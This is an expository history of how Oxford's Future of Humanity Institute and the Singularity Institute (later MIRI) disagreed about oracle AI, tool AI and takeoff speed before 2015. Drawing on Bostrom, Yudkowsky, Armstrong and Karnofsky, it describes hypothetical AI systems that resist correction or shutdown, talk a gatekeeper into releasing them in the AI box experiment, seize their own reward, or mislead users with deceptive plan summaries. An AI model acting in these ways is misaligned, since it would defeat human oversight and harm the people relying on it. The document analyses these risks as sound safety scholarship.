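# Disagreements between the Future of Humanity Institute and the Singularity Institute about AI risk before 2015

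## The two institutes and the people they shared

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Singularity Institute were the two main organisations writing about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence before 2015. FHI was a research group at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was a Californian non-profit built around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Both groups expected that people might one day build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, and both thought that a careless attempt could end human history. They disagreed about whether a machine that only answers questions would be safer, how quickly AI would pass from human level to superintelligence, and whether one power would end up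 ruling the rest. They also disagreed about whether software copies of human brains should come first, how likely disaster was, and how to get people to listen.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. "Singularity" had several meanings at the time, and the one Yudkowsky favoured was the intelligence explosion, in which a machine that can improve its own design gets better at doing so with each round and soon surpasses human ability.

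According to the history on MIRI's website, the founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Yudkowsky did not come to see giving such a machine humane values as a problem in its own right until some time between 2000 and 2003. However, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology from Timelines, reports that the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The founders therefore had the word "Friendly" early, and the institute used "Friendly AI" to mean AI whose goals its designers build to match human values. By 2003 Yudkowsky had given up the belief that a superintelligence would arrive at human morality unaided.

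An early practical project was a programming language, Flare, which the institute launched in 2001 and cancelled in 2003. The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel began matching donations to it that winter. But its staff mostly wrote and tried to persuade people. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later reviewed MIRI's work, describes several years spent on public writing, on influencing intellectuals and on the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that ran from 2006 to 2012. Speakers covered robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine, and many did not share the hosts' worries. In *The Singularity Wars*, a sympathetic outsider's guide to these organisations, Fox (2013) thought the Summit was always off-topic.

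From about 2008, Yudkowsky put much of his effort into human rationality, meaning how people form false beliefs and how they might form fewer. Fox thought this worked very well for recruiting but was a distraction from AI risk. One reader replied that the detour was deliberate, because writing about high technology had not attracted enough people able to think sanely about the future.

Luke Muehlhauser, who became executive director in November 2011, cut most of this. The rationality training moved to a new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, and Singularity University, a separate teaching organisation, bought the Summit in December 2012. The institute agreed to give up its name as part of that deal. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013 and said it had also made the change because researchers had told its staff that they could feel awkward working somewhere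 with a narrow or "partisan" name. The institute then put work on the mathematics of Friendly AI ahead of outreach. MIRI now calls for a halt to AI development until someone has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and Bostrom founded FHI that year with a small portion of it. According to FHI lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a university dinner. The journalist Tom Ough repeats the story in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), but also reports Bostrom's recollection that there was no single turning point. The first grant covered a few people for three years. On its first website, in October 2005, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort" at working out where the species was heading in the long run.

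AI was a small part of that effort at first. The fullest account is Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training, joined in January 2006 and stayed until FHI closed. According to him, the first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Alongside it the staff worked on global catastrophes of every kind and on how to reason about events with no precedent. They also wrote about extraterrestrial life, moral uncertainty and the feasibility of whole brain emulation (a software copy of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person does). From 2013 they studied the risks that insurers run when they all rely on the same models. Some of this variety arose because FHI had few unrestricted funds, so its researchers took on less relevant topics to pay the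 bills.

FHI's focus on AI grew out of a book that Bostrom began in 2009 about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest. An early manuscript circulated in January 2011 at FHI's first conference explicitly about AI, and the finished book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014. AI safety and AI governance then became FHI's signature subjects. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

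The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford did not exist until 2005. For some years afterward, AI was a sideline at FHI, whereas AI was the Singularity Institute's reason for existing. Most of the texts that allow a real comparison of the two institutes' views date from 2008 or later.

### What both sides took for granted

The first common premise was that superintelligence is possible and might not be far off. Bostrom had argued in the late 1990s that computers powerful enough for human-level AI would arrive between 2004 and 2024. Few mainstream thinkers then expected fast progress, and Sandberg describes FHI as somewhat unusual in thinking the matter worth examining.

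The second premise was that a superintelligence need not have humane goals. Bostrom's 2012 paper "The Superintelligent Will" gave this premise its standard form in two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so becoming more intelligent does not make a machine kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. A machine whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to make paperclips both do better if nobody switches them off or rewrites their goals, and if they have more resources. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, the paperclip machine improves itself to serve its task and ends up turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Yudkowsky had reached the idea behind the first thesis by 2003.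 Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute wrote about the second in a 2010 paper on the "basic AI drives" that the researcher Steve Omohundro had described.

The third premise was that a first mistake could be final. It follows from the other two if the machine is capable enough, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals has a reason to resist correction and the means to do so. Engineers normally learn from failures such as a bridge collapse, but this failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

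Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" gave a utilitarian argument for putting safety well ahead of speed. If the future could hold an enormous amount of value, every year of delay in reaching it wastes some. But the years lost to delay are a tiny fraction of the time available, while extinction loses everything. Yudkowsky, who had set out in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, was by then moving toward the same view.

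None of the three premises contains a probability or a date, so two people could accept all of them and still disagree about whether the risk was one in ten or nine in ten, or about which kind of machine to build first.

### People who worked with both

Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky knew each other before either institute existed. In the 1990s all three belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically improve the human body and lifespan. Yudkowsky often corresponded with Bostrom. He wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and spoke at FHI's conference on the subject that year. He and Bostrom then wrote "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" together. Ough treats that co-authorship as the moment when Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia.

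Carl Shulman is the clearest example of someone who worked with both institutes. In 2005 he was the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI trying to persuade a human to release it. Shulman let it out. He became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, and by 2021, according to EA Forum's *Carl Shulman*, he was a research associate at FHI. His collaboration with Oxford began well before that. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, he wrote "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity" with Sandberg in 2010. He later published with Bostrom on embryo selection, and with Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong on races between AI projects.

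Armstrong was based in Oxford. He wrote an FHI technical report in 2010, and FHI hired him as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011. His link to the California institute was "Corrigibility" (2015), a paper he wrote with Yudkowsky and two other MIRI researchers about designing AI that lets people correct it. FHI hired Daniel Dewey for the same kind of research in 2012. Sandberg mentions no Singularity Institute post for either man, but he was writing the Oxford institute's history and had little reason to.

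Robin Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and a research associate at FHI. The title page of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) lists both positions and identifies Yudkowsky as a research fellow of MIRI, which published the book.

People from the two institutes also met directly, discussing future plans over breakfast after a conference in Oxford in December 2012. Jaan Tallinn, who matched donations to the Singularity Institute in the winter of 2010–11, occasionally visited FHI's offices.

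### The two blogs

Hanson started *Overcoming Bias* on 20 November 2006 as a group blog about correcting one's own errors of judgement. FHI supported it, and Sandberg counts it as part of the institute's outreach. Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* reproduces an early list of 21 contributors, including Bostrom, Sandberg and Rebecca Roache from FHI, as well as Yudkowsky and Shulman. According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, and Yudkowsky wrote daily from August 2007. Yudkowsky's own page about the blog, also titled *Overcoming Bias*, gives its traffic as about a quarter of a million page views a month.

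The best-known argument between the two circles therefore took place on a blog backed by Oxford. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated there whether a single AI project could quickly pull ahead of the rest of the world.

Early in 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new community site, *LessWrong*, and Hanson kept *Overcoming Bias* as a personal blog. FHI sponsored *LessWrong* but contributed little to it directly. The site mattered much more to the Singularity Institute, which called it a key venue for recruitment in its review of 2009 and noted that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011) quotes *LessWrong*'s description of itself, which still listed both institutes as associated bodies. Shulman joined Hanson's blog as a co-author in 2012.

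Because the two institutes shared people, it is hard to treat agreement between them as independent confirmation. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion, they had often been reading each other for years. Their disagreements are more informative because they persisted through that long exchange.

### Whose view is it?

Neither institute had an official doctrine. FHI's published goals changed several times, and no version before 2015 contains a claim about AI. In October 2008, the stated goal was only "to bring excellent scholarship to bear on big picture questions for humanity." The Singularity Institute's stated mission committed it to safe AI but did not specify how fast AI would develop or what form it should take. A "view of FHI" is therefore the view of whoever wrote the paper, and colleagues did not always agree.

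FHI's researchers disagreed about whether superintelligence would be an agent, an AI that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Much of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* concerns agents. Eric Drexler, the engineer who pioneered the idea of nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011, while Bostrom was writing the book. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by FHI, Drexler argued that there is often little need for agents, and that a wide range of AI services could provide most of the benefits without some of the risks.

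The Singularity Institute's staff was similarly split. Ben Goertzel was its director of research from 2007 to 2010 and worked there only on OpenCog, a project to build general AI. During that time, Yudkowsky was arguing that nobody yet knew how to build general AI safely. Goertzel left the post after the institute stopped giving OpenCog priority.

Hanson is the easiest person to misplace. The title page of the 2013 book makes the debate look like a dispute between Oxford and California, but Hanson was arguing as an economist at a university in Virginia. Readers can't check a claim such as "FHI expected AI to develop gradually" unless it names the person who held that view.

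### The main texts

The disagreements are on record chiefly in these works:

- 2006: Bostrom, "What is a Singleton?", on a world order with one decision-making body at the top.
- 2008: Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.
- 2008: Sandberg and Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which grew out of an FHI workshop in May 2007.
- November–December 2008: the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, which MIRI issued as a book in September 2013.
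- 2010: Shulman and Sandberg, "Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity".
- May 2012: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", an outsider's critique that proposed "tool AI", software that works out and displays plans but does not carry them out.
- 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, "Thinking Inside the Box", on oracles, AIs that act on the world only by answering questions.
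- 2012: Bostrom, "The Superintelligent Will".
- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*.

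## AI that only answers questions or proposes plans

Both institutes assumed that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction. One natural response is to build a machine that only answers questions or proposes plans, and leaves people to decide whether to act on them. By 2008 Yudkowsky had heard the question-answering proposal often enough to treat it as a standard mistake. Its supporters usually believed that it made Friendly AI unnecessary.

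Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom believed that limiting an AI to answering questions or proposing plans would make it safe, but they differed over how much the limit would help. Bostrom and Armstrong, at FHI, regarded an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, as a partial safety measure worth studying. Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute, expected that making an oracle safe would take nearly as much work as making any superintelligence safe. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell proposed tool AI, which would suggest plans but not carry them out. He thought this would avoid the danger, and people at both institutes argued against him.

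### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom set out the possible designs in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised the first part of the chapter in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). The oracle and tool examples below are Bostrom's, and a member of Grace's group suggested the other two.

| Type | What it does | A limited version that already exists |
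|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Pocket calculator, search engine |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own in the world, in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range goals | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Does its job without pursuing goals, because its designers did not build it to | Spreadsheet, flight control system |

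Bostrom argued that each type of AI can do what the others do. Someone with an oracle can ask it for the easiest way to get something done and then follow the instructions, or even ask it for the source code for a genie. Someone with a genie can use it as an oracle by commanding it only to answer questions. A sovereign whose goal is to obey the spirit of the commands that people would have given a genie will behave much like a genie. The types therefore lead to roughly the same power in the end, but differ in their safety precautions.

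Judged by the precautions they allow, oracles are safer than genies, and genies are safer than sovereigns. People can confine an oracle and give it modest goals, such as answering truthfully while otherwise disturbing the world as little as possible. A genie is much harder to confine because it has to act in the world to be useful. Neither precaution suits a sovereign, so its designers have to get its goals right on the first attempt.

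Bostrom thought that an owner's ability to order a genie to stop made it only slightly safer than a sovereign. The order would work if the genie had made a harmless mistake, but a genie that had come to treat an earlier command as its final goal would have no reason to obey a new one.

But Bostrom doubted the whole ranking. An oracle gives enormous power to whoever operates it, and that person might be corrupt or foolish. Designers could build a sovereign that favoured no person or group and resisted attempts to take it over. They could even give it an abstract aim, such as bringing about whatever is fairest, without knowing what that would require. Rivals might agree to such a machine because none of them could tell whom it would favour.

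Bostrom also had doubts about the modest goals themselves. A machine that places great value on answering correctly, or on having little effect on the world, ranks possible futures differently from the people who built it. With enough care the difference might never matter, but he thought there was a case against deliberately introducing even a small mismatch. He concluded that only further research could determine which type of AI would be safest.

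### Why answering questions takes goals

According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, Bostrom first suggested the name "Oracle AI". Yudkowsky gave his main objections to the idea in his *Overcoming Bias* post *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He began with the proposal as he usually heard it, which was that an AI that only answered questions would need no goals and so would not need to be Friendly.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn, work out what its data mean, and pick one answer from all the possible ones. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives more than 10^147 strings of a hundred characters, and hardly any of them are true and useful answers to a given question. Anything that reliably finds one of the good strings is searching very hard in a particular direction. Yudkowsky called that direction a "goal", though he did not mind if people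 preferred another word.

He thought people miss this because answering a question feels effortless to them. Someone who hears "What time is it?" and replies "7:30" does not notice that they wanted to answer, used a watch that had to be bought, and turned their head with a skill learned in infancy. People imagining an oracle picture the reply and forget the work needed to produce it. A goal of answering questions would also create subgoals, including finding better methods of solving problems, gathering more information and improving the AI's own code.

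Yudkowsky then argued that a strong search for one thing can have large effects on everything else. Natural selection favoured only successful reproduction, but it produced humans, who have drives of their own and have altered much of the Earth's land. An oracle that maximised the number of questions it answered might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions.

The obvious repair, a rule against affecting the world, can leave the machine unable to choose between actions. Yudkowsky considered a version in which any effect, other than through the answers, counts as infinitely bad. Running a computer moves electrons and may spin a hard drive, whose gravity shifts objects outside the room by minute distances, and small disturbances can grow into large ones. Every action therefore has some chance ε of breaking the rule. If an action is worth u when it doesn't break the rule, its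 expected value is (1 − ε) × u + ε × (−∞), which is minus infinity however large u is, so all actions tie.

He admitted that this was a silly version, though he had heard people propose it. A large finite penalty would avoid the arithmetic problem, but the designers would still have to define which effects count, and which messages count as answers to the question the programmers meant to ask. People draw these distinctions easily, but a machine that learns about the world in its own way might not draw them in the same places. Bostrom made almost the same point six years later, noting that scientists had abandoned concepts such as phlogiston and that a superintelligence might likewise abandon the concepts its designers had used to write its goal.

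Even an AI that only answers questions poses a problem, because its answers have consequences. The oracle will warn its users that an answer would lead them to destroy something they value only if it cares about the consequences as they do. To make it care in that way, its designers would have to build human values into it, which is the task of Friendly AI.

Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" when solving it would require general AI. Yudkowsky adapted the term, calling an oracle "FAI-complete" if someone could type in "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" and get a correct answer. Whoever built such an oracle would already have solved Friendly AI.

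That argument applies only to an oracle with very broad abilities. Bostrom described a mathematics oracle that would accept only questions in a formal language and could help with mathematics without knowing anything about right and wrong. But he saw it as a stepping stone, and the institutes were chiefly concerned with general superintelligence. Yudkowsky gave good reasons to expect that a general oracle would involve a powerful search and be difficult to design, though he did not claim that building one was impossible. His argument also has a gap, because searching hard for a good answer is not obviously the same as trying to change the world.

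### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky based his proposal on that gap. His critique of the Singularity Institute also covered the organisation's record, but the argument about AI design became one of the best-known parts of the critique. A *LessWrong* user reposted that argument separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't rewarded for getting the user to accept a route, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose. Karnofsky thought general AI could work the same way.

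Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after a calculation. Both calculate which action would most increase some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then takes that action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely effects and other actions that would also result in a high P. Karnofsky believed that in nearly all existing software, programmers could separate the calculation from the step that follows, and so leave out the instruction to act.

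He had sketched this as a short program in a conversation with the donor Jaan Tallinn, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication. In plain language it runs as follows:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function U, a rule that gives every outcome a score.
2. For each possible action a, predict the outcome f(a, D) from the data.
3. Calculate the score U(f(a, D)) and keep the action with the highest one.
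4. Report that action to the user, in parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

To get an agent, a programmer would replace "report" in the last line with "execute".

Karnofsky insisted that a tool AI was not an oracle. He had found two kinds of oracle in the institutes' discussions. One was an unfriendly AI that people hoped to control by force, and the other was an AI carefully designed to want to give helpful answers. He thought designing that wish would probably be as hard as Friendly AI. A tool has no wishes. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong action first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

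Holden Karnofsky thought a tool AI would make much of the Singularity Institute's work unnecessary, including earlier theoretical work on Friendliness. He argued that people could examine the tool's reasoning, use it to help solve Friendly AI, and safely test a utility function before giving it to an agent.

Karnofsky had already answered three replies. One was that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program would have to be an agent. He expected software that could rewrite itself to arrive no earlier than software that could serve as a powerful tool. He also thought that people could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and end up with another tool.

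Others objected that a tool would need to go out and gather data. Karnofsky answered that it could display a proposal to gather more and wait. The last objection was that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky partly accepted this, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to use a theory of Friendliness. He thought the remedy would be security measures against reckless launches.

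Above all, Karnofsky complained that nobody had argued for the assumption that general AI would be an agent. The Singularity Institute's introductory paper mentioned oracles in passing and referred readers to the work of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Karnofsky thought that they too saw an oracle as a confined agent, so his complaint also applied to the Future of Humanity Institute. He found Yudkowsky's 2008 post vague because it did not explain why a powerful search could not run the way Google Maps does. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky reported that he had shown a draft to Muehlhauser, the institute's director, who conceded that its staff had not answered the point in clear writing.

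### The four missing parts

Yudkowsky's answer came later that year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), to which Muehlhauser and Shulman contributed. He called Karnofsky's design a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", which already shows that he did not accept the distinction between a tool and an oracle. He then went through the program and found four components that he described as "magical", meaning that nobody had yet explained how they would work:

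- a part that understands what the user wants;
- a model of the world good enough to predict what each action would lead to;
- a planner that finds a good action without checking every possible one;
- a part that explains the result to the user.

The planner matters because no program can check every possible action, and even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where a program can calculate the exact result of any sequence of moves. By his account, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves. They took another 15 years to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer, and they still could not calculate the shortest solution for every position.

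Karnofsky had imagined running something like human prediction on faster hardware. But people learned to solve a Rubik's Cube in 20 moves only by doing original research to invent a better method, so a planner that outperformed people would also need to do original research. The action it reached would depend both on how each action scored and on which actions its method could easily discover.

The part of the AI that explains the result is no simpler. A chess computer can tell a player to move a pawn, but its reason for the move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planner might name a DNA sequence and predict that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but no human could check the prediction by reading the sequence. A designer might then require every plan to be understandable, which means scoring what the user comes to believe.

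Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example of what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that he is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and ends his life, which removes the disease at no cost and makes the prediction true. Scoring the machine on the accuracy of the user's beliefs does not prevent this. Scoring it only on the outcome could favour a false explanation that leads the user to do what the machine rates as good.

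Karnofsky could reply that no sensible programmer would write those rules. Yudkowsky had heard that reply before. He said most designers, when shown a flaw, answered that they had meant something else. He wanted a mathematical specification so that a neutral judge could see what it implied. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent. According to Yudkowsky, Hutter came to accept after talking with the institute's staff that AIXI would kill its users and seize control of its own reward.

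Yudkowsky also denied that tools would make Friendly AI specialists unnecessary. He argued that anyone building a tool would still have to create a model of the world and locate the user within it. He compared Karnofsky's view to thinking that an analyst who improves sales for an orange company would be useless to a banana company. He granted that some of the work would disappear if people never let the machine modify itself.

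Yudkowsky responded to the complaint that the Singularity Institute had neglected tool AI by saying that few people found it an obvious solution. Ray Kurzweil, for example, wanted to merge humans with AI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AI that valued a certain kind of complexity. Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only makes suggestions. Computers reallocate their memory without asking, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people overlook such programs because they mostly see the ones that consult them.

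Karnofsky's default has proved less accurate as a forecast than it first seemed. Large language models reached most of the public as programs that wrote text for a person to use, but by 2026 their developers were also deploying them as agents that carried out long tasks.

The reply shows that Karnofsky's short program leaves out most of the difficult work. But an agent also needs three of the four missing parts, those for understanding instructions, predicting outcomes and finding good plans, so they cannot make a tool as dangerous as an agent. Only the fourth part, which explains the result, is specific to the tool. The tool's safety depends on it, because people can reject a bad plan only if they understand what it would do.

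### One request through both designs

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Armstrong imagined asking a superintelligent AI to "prevent human suffering". The AI finds two plans that would satisfy the request as worded. One is to kill everyone, since dead people do not suffer, and the other is to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal.

An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would show people both plans, and they would choose the second. This is the simplest version of the argument for tools, which Armstrong then made more realistic.

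The list would be far longer than two items. It might include plans to kill everyone with plagues, nuclear weapons or tiny robots, followed by many ways of lobotomising everyone, and perhaps no good plan at all. Armstrong agreed that even this list would be valuable, because people would discover that the machine had misunderstood them before it did any harm, and they could correct it and ask again.

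The entries would not read "kill all humans", however. A plan that a machine could carry out would consist of steps such as funding a particular laboratory, running an algorithm or emailing a politician. Nobody could tell from these steps what the plan would lead to, so people would have to rely on the summary, and the designers would have to specify what makes a summary good.

Suppose the designers specify that a summary of a plan is good if people in the future would agree that it was. Depending on how the designers had defined agreement, the AI could then describe a plan to kill everyone as a cure for everyone. It could do the same with a plan to alter people's minds until they agreed. If the designers instead write an objective definition but forget to include human autonomy, nothing in the definition would make the AI mention that a plan would end it. Armstrong concluded that the rule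 for summaries plays the role that the Friendly goal plays in an agent, and that writing this rule is nearly the whole problem.

The tool approach cannot also be used to choose among summaries of a plan, because people cannot tell which summary is best unless they know what the summaries describe. Designers could train the machine on small problems or check an occasional summary in detail. Armstrong thought such checks made a tool better than a free agent, but that they offered little protection when a plan affects the whole future.

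Grace found the same problem with genies that preview their actions. A preview has to leave out nearly everything, so the genie must know which details would upset its user. If it is wrong about the user's values, it will not know which details to show.

Armstrong did find a real difference between agents and tools. An agent could carry out a plan to prevent suffering by killing people one at a time, but people following that plan on a tool's advice would become suspicious after the first deaths and stop. He argued that this makes matters worse. A plan that people would abandon does not achieve the goal, so the tool would favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. It would also favour plans that gave the AI itself a larger role, because a superintelligence is one of the most useful resources for almost any purpose.

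This last argument depends on how the tool scores its plans. A commenter under the post pointed out that the problem arises if the score includes how people will react to seeing a plan. Karnofsky's program gives each action the score U(f(a, D)), and f can predict the outcome as if someone had carried out the action. In that case, the plan to kill people one by one gets a high score although nobody would follow it, and the tool displays it openly. Making a plan more attractive does not raise its score. Designers can therefore avoid some of the seduction that Armstrong feared, but they still need a rule for summaries.

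Another commenter objected that Karnofsky had in mind a weaker machine than Armstrong did, one whose reasoning people could inspect. That is a fair reading of Karnofsky, who gave transparency as one of the main advantages. Armstrong assumed superintelligence, but a tool of roughly human ability might be much safer than his post suggests, though that would not settle what to do about a superintelligence.

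Bostrom was at least as sceptical of tools in 2014. He argued that ordinary software fails constantly and is harmless to humanity only because it is weak, so it makes a poor model for a powerful machine. A strong search can also meet its target in ways nobody intended. In one experiment, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the usual component for storing charge. It turned its circuit board into a radio receiver and amplified the signals from nearby computers.

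A sufficiently powerful search might also produce plans for running the search itself, including ways to get more computing power, and so begin to behave like an agent though no one designed it to. Bostrom thought it would be better in that case to build an agent deliberately, because designers who kept its values separate from its beliefs would at least know where to look for its values.

Armstrong wrote that a tool seemed slightly safer than a free agent, "but not by much". He considered an oracle a more sensible approach for people who were not attempting full Friendly AI, but did not explain this preference at length in the post. One possible reason, suggested by Bostrom's argument, is that an oracle's designers choose its goal openly and can study it, whereas a tool may end up with goals its builders do not know about.

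### How much safety an oracle buys

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom of FHI concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. This was compatible with Yudkowsky's view. He thought that an oracle was possible and that giving it the right goal was "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem".

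The difference appears in the comments under *Dreams of Friendliness*, where a reader asked whether it would be worth making the first Friendly AI an oracle, or whether that would add only "another two bits of safety" to the 50 that the theory already provided. The person who replied was almost certainly Yudkowsky, since he called the subject "my own field". He wrote that because Bostrom thought the oracle idea might be important, he reconsidered it every year or so and asked how much safety it would add. Bostrom was one of the few people he did not disagree with lightly, but Yudkowsky wanted to call the machine a "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would have to do all the same theoretical work.

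The reader's figures were only illustrative. If each bit of safety halves the chance of disaster, 50 bits from the theory of Friendly AI would reduce it to about one in a million billion, and two more from the oracle design would make no practical difference. If the theory provides only two bits, the chance of disaster is one in four, and the oracle's two bits would reduce it to one in sixteen. An oracle is therefore most useful to people who doubt that anyone will complete the theory in time.

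The calculation assumes that the oracle design can work even if the theory fails. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to doubt this, because a rule such as "only answer questions, in the way the programmers meant" relies on the theory, so a mistake in the theory could make the rule fail too.

Bostrom thought that an oracle's goal could be comparatively simple. Its designers would have to specify that it should answer truthfully, avoid manipulating people and have little effect on the world, which would take less knowledge of human interests than designing a sovereign. He thought they might manage this without being able to specify human values completely, but he expected subtle problems even in defining "impact".

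He also argued that an oracle could be useful even if its designers got its goal wrong, because some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A mathematician could ask an untrustworthy oracle for a proof and then verify every step mechanically. Bostrom added that an oracle might answer truthfully only when it expected someone to check, so its correct answers to checkable questions would not show that its other answers could be trusted. Checking would help with mathematics, and perhaps with finding flaws in a proposed AI design, but much less with political or social questions.

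Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed more closely about the people who would use an oracle. Yudkowsky was uneasy about humans directing powers that no human could have invented, and he compared them to politicians who can launch nuclear weapons they could not have designed. He preferred a complete Friendly AI because it would look after the consequences itself. Bostrom had a similar worry, that an operator might be corrupt or unwise, and it led him to take sovereigns seriously.

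Yudkowsky and Armstrong still disagreed about where to put effort. Yudkowsky thought a team building an oracle would need almost the same people and theory as a team building a Friendly AI, so the oracle would not be an easier project. Armstrong thought oracles were worth studying even though they would fall short of a full solution. Neither had a way to measure how much safety was gained by keeping a human between the machine and the world. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky wrote that he had given substantial thought to what happens when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

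## How fast AI would pass from human level to superintelligence

The faster the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, the less time people would have to read and reject a machine's bad advice. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rewrite its own design to pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. The economist Robin Hanson also expected very rapid growth, but he thought a whole economy would share in it. Bostrom mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and expressed the speed of takeoff as a formula.

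Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how fast the takeoff would be, but they disagreed much more about whether it would be local. In a local takeoff, one AI or a small group races ahead, while in a global one the whole economy speeds up together. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of "singularity" and pointed out that any of them might be fast or slow, and also local or global.

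### A mind that improves itself

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better than people at designing machines, and that an explosion would unquestionably follow.

Yudkowsky's version depended on a difference between tools and minds. A faster computer helps an engineer, but the engineer's brain stays the same and eventually limits what the tools can do. An AI that improves its own thinking also gets better at making further improvements.

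In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a steady trend stops being steady once whoever produces it speeds up too. He gave the example of a chip company whose engineers double the speed of its chips every 18 months and are themselves programs running on those chips. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months and the one after that 4.5 months. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, which would allow unlimited doublings within three years. No real chip could do that, because something else would hold the engineers back first.

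Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. In Enrico Fermi's first pile, in Chicago in 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled in strength about every two minutes. If the figure had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would likewise either run out of improvements or improve very quickly. He thought a gradual takeoff was unlikely because the returns from self-improvement would have to diminish at exactly the right rate.

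Yudkowsky's main evidence came from evolution. Human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and natural selection produced the difference in a few million years, a short time by its standards. The result was a species that could build cities and go to the Moon. He inferred that a modest improvement in the design of a mind can bring an enormous gain in power. The comparison is evidence that large jumps in ability are possible, but it is weaker evidence that they would happen quickly, since natural selection took millions of years and did not get better at designing brains.

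### Growth across a whole economy

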